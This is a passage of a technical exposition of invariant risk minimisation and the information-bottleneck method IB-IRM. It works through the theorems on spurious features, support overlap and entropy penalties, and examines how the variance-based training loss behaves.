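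Suppose the invariant feature can be ±1 or ±3, the label is its sign, and the spurious feature is ±1. In training, the spurious feature always matches the label when the invariant feature is ±1, but sometimes has the opposite sign when it is ±3. A classifier with weights (0.4, 0.7) and a threshold of 0 makes no training errors, since it scores +0.5 even on the hardest combination, (3, −1). But it misclassifies (1, −1), with a score of −0.3, although both values occur separately in training.

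### A small spurious weight fits inside the margin

The general result, Theorem 3 in the paper, assumes the FIIF classification model with label noise at rate q, so no classifier can have an error below q. It also requires that

- the invariant features have support overlap and stay within a bounded range in training;
- the spurious features stay within a bounded range in training;
- the invariant features are strictly separable, which means that their training values keep a minimum distance c > 0 from the true decision boundary w*_inv · Z_inv = 0.

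The distance c is the margin. If joint support overlap also holds, ERM and IRM both reach the optimal worst-case error q, even though some of their solutions use the spurious features. If the spurious features can take values outside their training range, both methods fail, and no classifier that uses them is optimal.

The proof starts from the true rule and adds a small weight vector γ on the spurious features. Let M be the greatest length of the spurious feature vector in training. If ‖γ‖ is at most c/(2M), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

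|γ · Z_spu| ≤ ‖γ‖ · ‖Z_spu‖ ≤ c/2

The true rule's score is at least c away from zero on every training input, so the extra term cannot change the score's sign. The new classifier therefore makes the same predictions as the true one throughout training and has error q in every training environment. This is the lowest possible error in each environment, so the classifier solves ERM and also satisfies the IRM constraint. At test time, however, moving Z_spu far enough in the right direction changes the prediction even though the animal stays the same. In an environment that consists only of such inputs, the error is 1 − q.

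In the two-feature example, centring both bits gives c = ½ and M = ½, so the bound allows a spurious weight of up to half the invariant weight. The weights (1, 0.5) are exactly at that bound.

In this theorem, "fail" means that the set of solutions contains bad classifiers that the objective does not exclude. It does not mean that training will end at one of them, and an additional preference could select a good one. In the two-feature example, choosing the separating line with the widest margin, as a support vector machine does, gives w_spu = 0. Ahuja and colleagues warn that this does not work in general, citing label noise and mixed features, but it can fail without either. In the example with invariant values of ±1 and ±3, the widest-margin classifier weights the two features equally, because the background separates exactly those cases in which the animal gives the weakest evidence.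 Ahuja and colleagues instead propose a preference for low entropy.

The theorem also does not quite explain the failures that motivated it. In Example 2 of the linear unit tests, the test backgrounds come from the same ranges as in training, and every kind of pairing in the test data, such as a cow on sand, also occurs in training. A classifier that learned all of these pairings correctly should therefore do well on the test data. Yet with three training environments, ERM and IRM misclassify more than 40% of the test examples. The more likely explanation is that training stops while the model still relies mostly on the background, which predicts the animal correctly at least 95% of the time in training. The benchmark therefore mainly tests which feature a model learns first, while the theorem is about which perfect classifier it ends up with.

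### No method can cope with every change

Theorem 3 allows the spurious features to change freely but restricts the invariant ones. Theorem 2 shows why some restriction is needed. If the invariant features are bounded and strictly separable in training, but can take any values in test environments, then every deterministic algorithm has an error above q in some test environment.

Suppose there are two invariant features, and that all training examples of class 1 lie at (2, 1) or (2, −1) and all those of class 0 at (−2, 1) or (−2, −1). The rule "class 1 if z₁ + z₂ ≥ 0" fits these data perfectly, and so does "class 1 if z₁ − z₂ ≥ 0". At the new point (1, 4), the first rule gives class 1 and the second gives class 0. The training data would be the same whichever rule is true. An algorithm returns one classifier for these data, so it misclassifies the new point under at least one of the two rules.

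The general proof again uses the margin, the gap between the classes that normally makes classification easier. Because of this gap, tilting the true boundary slightly changes no training label, so infinitely many boundaries could have produced the data, and any two of them classify some inputs differently. More environments help only if they contain examples near the boundary.

This limit applies to every method, including IB-IRM. Ahuja and colleagues extend it to PIIF classification and to problems with more than two classes. They also apply it to the two-feature example, but their proof assumes at least two invariant features, so it does not strictly cover that example, which has only one. The conclusion still holds there if the threshold is unknown, because any threshold between 0 and 1 fits the training data, and different thresholds can classify an animal with X_inv = 0.5 differently.

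From this, Ahuja and colleagues conclude that support overlap of the invariant features is necessary. That is stronger than what the theorem proves, which is only that one cannot allow all environments. Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a weaker condition. Let F(P) be the set of linear classifiers on the invariant features that have the lowest 0–1 error under a distribution P of those features and the label. They require

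F(P_train) ⊆ F(Pᵉ) for every test environment e

where P_train is the equal mixture of the training environments. In words, every rule on the invariant features that is best in training must also be best at test.

In the example above, a test environment in which all class 1 examples lie at (5, 1) violates support overlap, because that point never occurs in training. But every line that separates the training classes puts (5, 1) on the correct side, so the condition of Deng and Jia holds. The condition fails for (1, 4). Values further from the boundary in roughly the same direction are harmless, but values in the region where the candidate boundaries disagree can be misclassified. When the invariant features are separable, support overlap implies the weaker condition, because a rule that classifies every training value correctly also classifies any subset of them correctly.

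The weaker condition seems more reasonable for real data, where test images rarely repeat the exact features of training images. But neither condition can be checked from the training data, because both concern latent features in unseen environments. The weaker condition also covers only the invariant features, so a classifier with a small weight on the background still fails.

### Why regression is different

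Linear regression does not have this problem. Squared error penalizes a predictor for adding even a small spurious term to the right answer, whereas in classification the same term doesn't change the predicted class until it is large enough to flip the sign of the output. In an FIIF regression problem, therefore, the best linear predictor puts no weight on the spurious features, and it is unique as long as no feature is a linear combination of the others. ERM finds it with enough data from a single environment. Least squares also solves the two-feature example when fitted to the labels 0 and 1, since the only perfect fit is Ŷ = X_inv.

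Under PIIF, ERM fails in regression too, but IRM can succeed. The guarantee proved by Arjovsky and coauthors (Theorem 1 in Ahuja and colleagues' paper) requires more than 2d training environments, where d is the number of input features, and a representation that is not zero everywhere. The environments must also be in "linear general position", which prevents them from being too alike.

To see what the condition does, write the true relation as Y = v* · X + ε, and let u be the difference between a candidate predictor's weights and v*. The IRM constraint then requires the representation matrix Φ to send the vector

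𝔼[Xᵉ(Xᵉ)ᵀ] u − 𝔼[Xᵉεᵉ]

to zero in every training environment. A matrix of rank r sends only a (d − r)-dimensional set of vectors to zero. General position means that for every non-zero u, the vectors from the different environments span more than d − r dimensions. They cannot all be sent to zero, so u must be zero and the predictor must be the true one.

The condition involves only averages of products of the features and the noise. Ahuja and colleagues show that it does not restrict the range of the features, because variables with a bounded range can have suitable averages. The training data can therefore come from a small region while the predictor remains correct at any distance from it, which Theorem 2 rules out for classification. However, this guarantee requires many environments. The linear unit tests have ten input features, so they would need more than 20 environments, and the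 default is three.

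## How does an entropy limit single out the invariant features?

Since the invariance constraint leaves many classifiers tied in FIIF problems, some other preference has to choose among them. Ahuja and colleagues prefer the classifier whose output has the least entropy. Their objective, IB-IRM, is

min over Φ, w of Σₑ hᵉ(w·Φ)

subject to

- average risk: (1/|ℰ_tr|) · Σₑ Rᵉ(w·Φ) ≤ r_th
- invariance: w ∈ argmin over w̄ of Rᵉ(w̄·Φ) for every e ∈ ℰ_tr

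Here hᵉ(w·Φ) is the entropy of the output in environment e, and r_th is the highest average risk the user will accept. IB-IRM selects the invariant predictor with the least entropy among those whose average risk is at most r_th. IB-ERM is the same problem without the invariance constraint.

The output is the score w·Φ(X), before a threshold turns it into a class. Limiting the entropy of the predicted class would not separate the tied classifiers, because they all predict the same classes on the training data. Bottleneck methods for neural networks usually limit the entropy of a hidden layer, but Ahuja and colleagues use the output because it is easier to analyse in a linear model. They say their results also hold if one minimises the average risk under a limit on entropy.

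### The two-feature example

In the earlier example of cows and camels, the label equals the invariant bit, and the spurious bit matches it with probability p. For p = 0.9, the possible selections of features compare as follows:

| Representation | Entropy (bits) | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 1.47 | 0 |
| Invariant bit | 1 | 0 |
| Spurious bit | 1 | 10% |
| Neither | 0 | 50% |

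Keeping both bits gives an entropy of 1.47 bits, with 1 bit from the animal and 0.47 bits from the uncertainty about the background once the animal is known. A less reliable background adds more entropy, and at p = 0.8 the total is 1.72 bits. With r_th = 0, only the first two rows are accurate enough, and of these the invariant bit has the lower entropy.

The same thing happens within the wedge of perfect classifiers. The weights (1, 0.5) produce four scores, ±0.75 when the bits agree and ±0.25 when they disagree, and the entropy of the score is 1.47 bits. The weights (1, 0) produce only the scores ±0.5, whose entropy is 1 bit. Any spurious weight other than zero splits the scores into four, so (1, 0.001) has the same entropy as (1, 0.5). Minimising the entropy therefore selects exactly the line down the middle of the wedge, which none of the risk penalties did. This doesn't require comparing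 environments, so IB-ERM would find the right classifier from a single environment.

This result depends on the risk threshold. At r_th = 0.1, the spurious bit alone becomes acceptable and ties with the invariant one. At r_th = 0.5, a constant prediction is acceptable and has the least entropy. The result also requires an occasional mismatch between the background and the animal. If p = 1, the two bits are copies of each other, and every row of the table except the last has an entropy of 1 bit and no errors. The first training environment of CS-CMNIST is like this because every digit there has its own colour, so only the second environment can make the entropy term favour shape over colour.

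### Why the bottleneck is not enough by itself

Ahuja and colleagues give an example in which the entropy limit selects the wrong feature. It has two invariant bits, and the label is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, apart from noise:

Y ← X₁ ⊕ X₂ ⊕ N

X_spu ← Y ⊕ V

X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coin tosses. N flips the label with the same probability q in every environment, and V flips the spurious copy of the label with a probability c that varies between environments. This is a PIIF problem because the spurious bit contains information about N.

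Suppose that q is 0.25 and that c is 0.2 in one training environment and 0.1 in the other. Neither X₁ nor X₂ alone has any information about the label. Together they allow an error of 25% and have an entropy of 2 bits. The spurious bit has a lower average error, 15%, and a lower entropy, 1 bit, so IB-ERM selects it at any achievable threshold below 50%. If the spurious bit is wrong 90% of the time in a new environment, the classifier has an error of 90% there.

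The 2-bit figure holds if the representation passes on both invariant bits unchanged. A nonlinear feature extractor could compute X₁ ⊕ X₂ itself, which has an entropy of only 1 bit. This would equal the entropy of the spurious bit, but the spurious bit would still have the lower error.

The invariance constraint removes the spurious bit under the cross-entropy loss, because the probability of label 1 given X_spu = 1 is 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. As in the two-feature example, it does not remove the bit under the 0–1 loss.

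### An example that needs both constraints

A third example combines the first two. It has one invariant bit and two spurious ones:

Y ← X_inv ⊕ N

X_bg ← X_inv ⊕ W

X_tag ← Y ⊕ V

We can read X_bg as the background, which tends to match the animal, and X_tag as a mark someone adds to the photograph after labelling it. Suppose again that the label noise is 0.25, that the background is wrong with probability 0.1 in both training environments, and that the tag is wrong with probability 0.2 in one and 0.1 in the other. The table gives averages over the two environments. The uncertainty remaining about the label given a representation is also the lowest cross-entropy loss a classifier can reach with it.

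| Representation | Entropy (bits) | Uncertainty left about the label (bits) | Same relation to the label in both environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| X_inv | 1.00 | 0.81 | yes |
| X_bg | 1.00 | 0.88 | yes |
| X_inv and X_bg | 1.47 | 0.81 | yes |
| X_tag | 1.00 | 0.60 | no |
| X_inv and X_tag | 1.91 | 0.50 | no |
| Nothing | 0 | 1.00 | yes |

ERM uses the tag because it lowers the loss from 0.81 to 0.50 bits. IRM rules out the tag, but X_inv alone and X_inv with the background both give a loss of 0.81 bits, so IRM still allows a classifier that relies on the background. Minimising the entropy breaks this tie in favour of X_inv alone.

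IB-ERM fails here. When r_th is set to ERM's loss of 0.50, IB-ERM has to use the tag. When r_th is 0.81, the tag alone has the same entropy as the invariant bit, X_inv, and is more accurate. IB-IRM selects X_inv alone if r_th is at least 0.81 and below 0.88. At 0.88 or above, the background alone is also acceptable and has the same entropy as X_inv.

### The proof for fully informative features

Theorem 4 in the paper of Ahuja and colleagues has one half for FIIF classification and another for PIIF regression. The FIIF half assumes the following:

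- The data follow the FIIF classification model with label noise at rate q.
- The invariant features are bounded and strictly separable in training, and they have support overlap.
- In every training environment, Z_spu ← A · Z_inv + Wᵉ. The matrix A is the same in all of them, and Wᵉ is bounded noise with mean zero, independent of Z_inv.
- The loss is the 0–1 loss, and r_th = q.

Under these conditions, the theorem states that every solution of IB-IRM and of IB-ERM has the optimal worst-case error q, while ERM and IRM fail. The spurious features may take any values at test time.

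The proof takes a classifier that uses the spurious features and constructs another with the same errors and lower entropy. Let the first classifier's score be a · Z_inv + b · Z_spu, with b ≠ 0.

1. No classifier can have an error below q in any environment. Since the average must not exceed q, the error is exactly q in each one. The classifier therefore makes the same predictions as the true rule throughout training (for continuous features, with probability one).
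2. Substituting the assumed equation for Z_spu turns the score into (a + bA) · Z_inv + b · W.
3. Now drop the noise, which leaves the new score (a + bA) · Z_inv. For any training value of Z_inv in class 1, the old score was at least 0 whatever the value of W. Its average over W is the new score, because W has mean zero and is independent of Z_inv. An average of numbers that are at least 0 is also at least 0, so the new score gives class 1 too. In the same way, scores that were always below 0 have an average below 0. The new classifier therefore makes the same predictions.
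4. The old score equals the new score plus the independent noise b · W, so by the lemma below it has more entropy.
5. The new classifier already has the lowest possible error in every environment. No other w can improve on it, so it satisfies the invariance constraint as well.

The original classifier was therefore not a solution, and every solution has b = 0. Such a solution agrees with the true rule on the training values of Z_inv, and support overlap means that no other values occur at test time. (In step 3, Ahuja and colleagues use the most unfavourable value of the noise instead of the average, with the same result.)

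The lemma says that adding independent noise to a variable raises its entropy. For example, the number of heads in one toss of a fair coin has 1 bit of entropy. The number in two tosses is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, which gives 1.5 bits. In general, let T = U + V, where U and V are independent and each takes at least two values but only finitely many. Once V is known, the only uncertainty left about T is the uncertainty about U, so

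I(T;V) = H(T) − H(T|V) = H(T) − H(U)

Mutual information is never negative, so H(T) is at least H(U). If they were equal, T and V would be independent. But when T takes its largest value, V must take its own largest value, which it does not always do. So T and V are dependent, and H(T) is strictly greater than H(U). The proof for continuous variables is similar, but uses a narrow interval below the largest value instead of the value itself.

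The invariance constraint has no effect in this half of the theorem because the best classifier satisfies it anyway (step 5). The argument also works within a single environment, whereas the regression guarantee for IRM needs many.

### What the proof depends on

An entropy limit singles out the invariant features mainly because the theorem assumes that the spurious features are a noisy function of the invariant ones. Any score that uses the spurious features therefore contains noise that one can remove without changing a prediction. If the dependence ran the other way, a score based on the spurious features could have lower entropy. The entropy term selects whichever sufficiently accurate score varies least, whether or not its features cause the label. In the kind of data the theorem assumes, that score uses only the invariant features.

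*Conditional entropy minimization principle* proposes a related objective and links it to the deterministic information bottleneck. Its proof that minimising this objective removes spurious features holds only "under some suitable assumptions".

The theorem's linear equation also excludes the two-feature example that motivates it, although the direct calculation above gives the same answer. At p = 0.9, the spurious bit is 1 for 90% of cows and 10% of camels. It differs from the animal's average by +0.1 or −0.9 for a cow and by −0.1 or +0.9 for a camel, so the noise depends on the animal. The matrix A also changes with p, because the difference between the two averages is 0.8 at p = 0.9 and 0.6 at p = 0.8. The theorem also does not cover Example 2 of the linear unit tests, where the background matches the animal with a probability that varies between environments.

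Ahuja and colleagues prove the theorem for both discrete and continuous features. The discrete version requires each component of W to take at least two values, but this is not quite sufficient. If two spurious features are exact copies of each other in training, their difference is always 0, so adding it to the score leaves the entropy unchanged, and the classifier fails once the copies differ at test time. The proof must also assume that no weighted sum of the components of W is constant. In the continuous version, the joint density of W ensures this.

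The continuous version has a more serious gap, because the proof does not check that the new classifier's weights meet the required minimum length, and they may not. Ahuja and colleagues set this minimum because shrinking all the weights lowers the differential entropy without changing any prediction. They also add a little independent noise to the output so that its entropy cannot fall without limit.

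Suppose that Z_inv is uniform on the intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, that the label is its sign, and that Z_spu = Z_inv + W with W uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. Let the minimum length of the weights be 1. The weights (1, 0) give a score with a differential entropy of 1 bit. The weights (0.8, −0.6) have the same length and give the score

0.8 · Z_inv − 0.6 · Z_spu = 0.2 · Z_inv − 0.6 · W

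This score always has the correct sign in training, since its size is never below 0.14. It lies in two intervals with a total length of 0.64, so its entropy is at most −0.64 bits. Dropping the noise would give the weights (0.2, 0), which are too short, and stretching them to length 1 adds 2.3 bits of entropy. The only accurate weights of length 1 that ignore the spurious feature are (1, 0), and longer ones have higher entropy. Therefore, every solution of IB-ERM and IB-IRM in this example uses the spurious feature when a small amount of noise is added. At Z_inv = 1 and Z_spu = 5, the weights (0.8, −0.6) give a score of −2.2, which puts the point in the wrong class.

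The theorem requires at least two invariant features, but similar counterexamples exist with two, so the claim for continuous features does not hold in general with this constraint. The proof would work if every training score had to lie at least some fixed distance on the correct side of zero. Averaging over W would preserve that distance, so the new classifier would always be allowed. The discrete version does not have this problem, because Shannon entropy does not depend on scale.

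### Partially informative features in regression

The other half of Theorem 4 concerns linear regression with squared error. It keeps the existing IRM guarantee's requirement of more than 2d training environments in linear general position. It also assumes the label noise is correlated with the spurious features in at least one training environment, which makes ordinary least squares put weight on those features. Under these conditions, ERM and IB-ERM fail, while IRM and IB-IRM succeed.

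Under these conditions, only two predictors satisfy the invariance constraint. One is the true rule, whose average risk is the noise variance σ_ε². The other predicts 0 for every input, and its average risk is the label variance σ_Y². This constant predictor is invariant because no rescaling of 0 improves it in any environment. Its output never varies, so it also has the least possible entropy, and IB-IRM would select it whenever the risk threshold allowed.

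The threshold therefore has to satisfy

σ_ε² ≤ r_th < σ_Y²

so that only the true rule remains. The theorem as stated allows r_th to equal σ_Y², but the constant predictor would then be acceptable and would win. The proof uses the strict inequality.

In the small regression problem of Arjovsky and coauthors, the rule Ŷ = X₁ has risks of 10 and 20, so its average risk is 15. The label variances are 20 and 40, so predicting 0 has an average risk of 30. IB-IRM selects the correct rule, Ŷ = X₁, for any risk threshold from 15 up to, but not including, 30.

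IB-ERM also fails on this problem. When the threshold equals ERM's risk, IB-ERM is identical to ERM, as Ahuja and colleagues point out. A looser threshold does not help. At r_th = 15, the predictor Ŷ = 0.295 · X₂ is accurate enough to meet the threshold, and its output has about 1.2 bits less entropy than X₁ in both environments. The spurious feature X₂ predicts the label so well that IB-ERM can shrink its weight by 70% and still meet the threshold.

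In this half, the entropy term does not contribute to IB-IRM's success, because the invariance constraint and the threshold already leave only one predictor. The only other predictor that minimising entropy could select is the useless one. Theorem 4 thus shows that IB-IRM works in two settings where one of its two principles would have been enough.

### Classification that needs both terms

Theorem 11, in the paper's appendix, generalises the example with the background and the tag to a setting where both terms matter. The label is a noisy linear threshold function of several binary invariant features. One group of spurious features copies the label with an error rate u that is different in each training environment. The other group copies the invariant features with an error rate that stays the same throughout training. The loss is the cross-entropy, and the entropy measured is that of the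 representation instead of the output.

The proof goes through the possible sets of features. If a set includes a copy of the label, the probability of label 1 when every feature in the set is 0 rises with u. This probability therefore differs between environments, so the invariance constraint excludes the set. For example, with one invariant feature, one copy of the label and label noise of 0.25, the probability is 3.6% at u = 0.1 and 7.7% at u = 0.2.

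The remaining sets all satisfy the constraint and contain only invariant features and copies of them. The copies add no information about the label once the invariant features are known, so IRM allows sets with or without them. But each copy has its own noise, which adds entropy, so IB-IRM excludes them all.

Theorem 11 is narrower than Theorem 4 in some respects. The representation can only keep or discard whole input columns, so the learner must receive the features unmixed. The invariant features and the label noise must have the same distribution in all environments, including unseen ones, whereas Theorem 4 allows the distribution of the invariant features to change. The threshold r_th must also be low enough to exclude less accurate feature sets, which meant staying below 0.88 in the example. Theorem 11 shows that the two terms can be useful together, but for a much simpler learning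 problem than those IB-IRM is meant for.

### Which method succeeds under which assumptions

The table below follows Ahuja and colleagues' summary table of their own and earlier results, and adds the main extra conditions. "Yes" means that every solution of the objective has the optimal worst-case risk, and "No" means that some solutions do not.

In the row for FIIF classification where both kinds of features have support overlap, the conference version of the paper requires overlap only for each kind separately, while the revised version requires joint overlap. The result in the row for PIIF classification with overlap of both kinds comes from Rosenfeld and coauthors, who studied a model in which the label causes both the invariant and the spurious features.

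| Problem | Overlap of invariant features | Overlap of spurious features | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | Main extra conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, FIIF or PIIF | no | yes or no | no | no | no | no | Invariant features bounded and separable in training; no method succeeds |
| Classification, FIIF | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | Spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus independent noise; r_th = q; scale problem for continuous features |
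| Classification, PIIF | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | Binary, unmixed features; fixed distribution of the invariant features |
| Classification, FIIF | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Joint overlap |
| Classification, PIIF | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | The model of Rosenfeld and coauthors |
| Regression, FIIF | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | For IB-ERM, r_th at the lowest possible risk |
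| Regression, PIIF | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | More than 2d varied environments; for IB-IRM, r_th below the risk of predicting 0 |

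## How is the entropy term computed and trained?

A network cannot be trained directly on the form of IB-IRM used in the theorems. The 0–1 loss has no useful gradient, the invariance constraint contains a separate optimisation problem for each environment, and the entropy of the output depends on an unknown density. Ahuja and colleagues therefore train on a weighted sum of three differentiable terms, using the variance of the representation in place of its entropy.

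### From constraints to a loss

With w fixed at 1, as in IRMv1, each constraint becomes a penalty:

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1‖² + ν · hᵉ(Φ) ]

The middle term is the IRMv1 penalty, and ν is the weight on the entropy term. The objective no longer includes the risk threshold r_th, so ν alone determines how much accuracy the model gives up for lower entropy.

The replacement for the entropy comes from Kirsch, Lyle and Gal (2020), in *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks*. To give differential entropy a lower limit, Kirsch and coauthors add independent noise ε to the representation T. Since the sum is at least as uncertain as the noise alone,

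h(T + ε) ≥ h(ε)

The noise added to the representation is Gaussian with variance 1/(2πe), about 0.059. This noise has an entropy of exactly zero, so the entropy of the noisy representation cannot be negative.

They also need an upper bound that is easy to compute. Of all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the most entropy, so

h(T) ≤ ½ ln(2πe · Var(T))

For a layer with several units, the sum of these bounds is still an upper bound. Kirsch and colleagues derive three penalties from it: the log-variance, the log-variance within each class, and the mean squared length of the representation. Ahuja and colleagues use the plain variance, which rises and falls with the bound. Their final loss is

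Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1‖² + γ · Var(Φ) ]

With λ = 0 this is IB-ERM, and with γ = 0 it is IRMv1. One training step, with the variance taken at the last hidden layer and within each environment, looks like this:

```
risk = invariance = bottleneck = 0
for each training environment e:
    x, y = a batch of inputs and labels from e
    z = features(x)                  # last hidden layer
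    s = last_layer(z)                # class scores
    risk       += cross_entropy(s, y)
    g           = d/dw cross_entropy(w * s, y) at w = 1
    invariance += g^2
    bottleneck += mean over units of Var(z) in the batch
loss = risk + λ * invariance + γ * bottleneck
update features and last_layer by the gradient of loss
```

Averaging the variances of the units instead of summing them affects only the size of γ. With 256 units, the sum is 256 times the average.

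The Gaussian bound can be far above the true entropy, and is loosest for good classifiers. Suppose the scores for two classes lie in narrow intervals of width 0.1 around +1 and −1. Their entropy is about −2.3 bits, while the Gaussian bound is about 2.0 bits. Moving the intervals to +10 and −10 leaves the entropy the same but multiplies the variance by 100. The variance penalty therefore discourages the model from separating the classes widely, whereas a penalty on the entropy would not.

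### The two-feature example again

In the example with one invariant and one spurious bit, let c = 2p − 1, which is the correlation between the two bits. The variance of the score is

¼ · [ (w_inv + c·w_spu)² + (1 − c²)·w_spu² ]

Small weights always give a small variance, so a fair comparison has to hold something else fixed, such as the worst-case margin, which is the score on the hardest input, measured in the right direction. This margin is ½ for both the weights (1, 0) and (1.5, 0.5). At p = 0.9, the variance is 0.25 for the first pair and 0.925 for the second, so the penalty favours the first, which ignores the background. The variance also changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can reduce it, whereas the entropy of the score is the same for (1, 0.001) as for (1, 0.5).

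The same variance can be written in terms of the scores. Let a be the amount by which the score points towards the correct label when the bits agree, and d the amount when they disagree. The average score is zero, so the variance is p·a² + (1 − p)·d², and the loss of IB-ERM becomes

p · [ℓ(a) + γa²] + (1 − p) · [ℓ(d) + γd²]

Both brackets contain the same function, which has a single minimum for the logistic loss, so the best a equals the best d. That requires w_spu = 0. This result holds for every positive γ and needs only one environment. In this example, an ℓ2 penalty on the weights always left some weight on the background, so the variance penalty improves on it.

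But the result relies on every cow having the same invariant feature. Suppose instead that the invariant feature is ±1 half the time and ±3 otherwise, and its sign is the label. The spurious feature is ±1, and it matches the label 90% of the time when the invariant feature is ±1 and 50% of the time when it is ±3. A score that uses only the invariant feature has 2 bits of entropy, and any other score that makes no training errors has about 2.7, so minimizing entropy among these scores would correctly select the invariant one. The variance penalty still leaves a positive weight on the spurious feature for every γ above zero. With the logistic loss and γ = 0.1, the best weights are about 0.45 on the invariant feature and 0.30 on the spurious one.

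Replacing entropy with variance can change which features are favoured by the objective, even in an FIIF problem with clean labels. The variance penalty draws all scores within a class towards one value, much as least squares does. Using the background helps to even out the scores if it is most reliable where the animal gives weak evidence. The widest-margin classifier would not use the background in this case, and plain gradient descent on the logistic loss would eventually converge to that classifier.

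### Theorem 5: faster learning

In the original two-feature example, ERM also ends up ignoring the background, though very slowly. Theorem 5 of Ahuja and colleagues says that the variance penalty speeds this up. They code both features as ±1, replace the logistic loss by the exponential loss e⁻ᵐ, set λ = 0 and let gradient descent run in continuous time from zero weights. Write x = w_inv + w_spu for the score when the features agree and y = w_inv − w_spu for the score when they disagree. Then

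dx/dt = 2p · (e⁻ˣ − 2γx)

dy/dt = 2(1 − p) · (e⁻ʸ − 2γy)

These two equations differ only in rate. At p = 0.9, x changes nine times as fast as y does at the same value, because the features agree nine times as often as they disagree. The spurious weight is (x − y)/2, which is half the amount by which y lags behind x.

With the penalty, x and y both stop at the value where e⁻ˣ = 2γx. Once x has stopped, y catches up and the spurious weight vanishes. Without the penalty,

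x = ln(1 + 2pt) and y = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

and both grow forever. The gap between them approaches ln 9, or about 2.2, and never closes. The ratio of the spurious to the invariant weight falls only because the invariant weight keeps growing, at the pace of a logarithm.

The theorem guarantees that IB-ERM brings this ratio down to ε by time W₀(1/(2γ)) / (2(1 − p)ε), where W₀ is the Lambert function, the inverse of z·eᶻ. For p = 0.9, γ = 0.58 and ε = 0.001, that is about 2,600 units of time. At that point, the ratio is at most 0.001 for IB-ERM and still at least 0.09 for ERM.

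These bounds are loose. Solving the equations directly gives a ratio of 0.001 for IB-ERM after about 17 units of time, compared with about 0.40 for ERM. The ratio for ERM is still about 0.15 at 2,600 units and would take around 10⁴⁷⁷ units to reach 0.001.

The faster training, however, leaves the classifier correct but less confident. At γ = 0.58 the final score is only about 0.5, compared with 2.9 at γ = 0.01, where reaching the same ratio takes about 340 units. The theorem also omits the IRMv1 term, and Ahuja and coauthors leave the joint effect of that term and the variance penalty to future work. Nor does the theorem cover data like the ±1 and ±3 example, where training with the penalty converges faster to a classifier that still uses the background.

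### Which layer, which variance, which weight?

The theory places the entropy limit on the output. On both coloured-digit datasets, Ahuja and colleagues tried the output and the penultimate layer (the last hidden layer), and found the penultimate layer much more effective. Their reported results for these datasets all use it. The settings differ a good deal between experiments:

| Data | Where the penalty acts | Values of γ |
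|---|---|---|
| Linear unit tests | Output of a linear model | Random, between 0 and 0.99 |
| AC-CMNIST and CS-CMNIST | Penultimate layer, 256 units | Evenly spaced grid from 0.1 to 18,000 |
| Terra Incognita | 2,048 features from a pretrained network | Random on a log scale, 0.1 to 100,000 |
| COCO | Not specified | 1, without tuning |

The grid for the coloured digits is oddly coarse at small weights. For IB-ERM it has 25 evenly spaced values, so it goes from 0.1 to about 750 in one step. For IB-IRM the 25 trials must cover both λ and γ, which leaves five values of each, and the second value is about 4,500. If the best weight is between 1 and 100, this search cannot find it.

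Annealing means introducing a penalty gradually or after a delay, so that the network first learns something useful about the label. On COCO, both penalty weights rise linearly to 1 over the first 200 epochs. On Terra Incognita, the number of annealing steps is also chosen at random, between 1 and 10,000, separately for each penalty.

One can compute the variance within each environment or over the pooled data. The derivation permits both, because knowing the environment cannot raise the average entropy, so the pooled entropy is an upper bound on the average within environments. Ahuja and coauthors report that the two work equally well. They are not the same penalty, though, since

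pooled variance = average variance within environments + variance of the environments' means

and the pooled version therefore also penalises a difference in average output. That is undesirable when the classes are not equally common everywhere. In Example 2 of the linear unit tests, cows make up 30%, 50% and 70% of the three training environments. A perfect classifier with scores of ±1 has a pooled variance of 1, of which about 0.11 comes only from these differences in class balance.

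### Collapse and rescaling

If γ is too large, the representation collapses to a constant. In the constrained problem, r_th rules this out because a constant prediction is too inaccurate, but the weighted loss has no such limit. In the two-feature example with the logistic loss, the best score is about 1.18 at γ = 0.1, 0.22 at γ = 1 and 0.025 at γ = 10. The corresponding probabilities for the correct class are 76%, 56% and 51%. An exact optimiser would still classify every input correctly, but in a real network, training noise can easily obscure such small differences.

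Placing the penalty on a hidden layer creates the opposite problem, in which the penalty may have no effect. Suppose the network divides every value in the penultimate layer by 10 and multiplies the weights of the last layer by 10. The predictions stay the same, so the risk and the IRMv1 penalty do too, but the variance falls by a factor of 100 even though the network has discarded no information. Repeating this rescaling can bring the variance term arbitrarily close to zero for any γ.

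Kirsch and colleagues demonstrate this on MNIST with a 128-dimensional representation. After every epoch, they shrink the representation and enlarge the last layer's weights to compensate. Without noise, the entropy keeps falling and the error rate does not change until the numbers become too small for floating-point arithmetic. With fixed-size noise, shrinking the representation weakens the signal relative to the noise, and the error rate rises as the entropy approaches zero. They conclude that regularising entropy is meaningful only with noise.

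Ahuja and coauthors drop the noise from their final loss because variance, unlike differential entropy, has a lower limit. This keeps the loss from falling indefinitely but does not prevent the rescaling. As evidence that the approximation works, they also cite an experiment by Kirsch and coauthors on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs. The networks in that experiment had added noise, so it gives only limited support for a penalty without noise. When Kirsch and coauthors left the noise out in a comparison on CIFAR-10, another image dataset, they found that the penalty on squared length had only a very weak effect.

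Weight decay, an ℓ2 penalty on the weights, offers some protection, because enlarging the last layer then costs something. If α is the weight-decay coefficient, w the last layer's weights and V the variance, the cheapest rescaling by a factor k gives

min over k of [ α·k²‖w‖² + γ·V/k² ] = 2‖w‖ · √(αγV)

and no further rescaling can reduce this product. The AC-CMNIST experiments include an ℓ2 penalty with coefficient 0.001. The CS-CMNIST experiments use no weight decay, so their loss has the same lower limit with the variance term as without it. Whatever the penalty does there must come from the path that training takes in its 2,000 steps, and the proof about minimum-entropy solutions does not explain it.

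### Does the penalty limit information?

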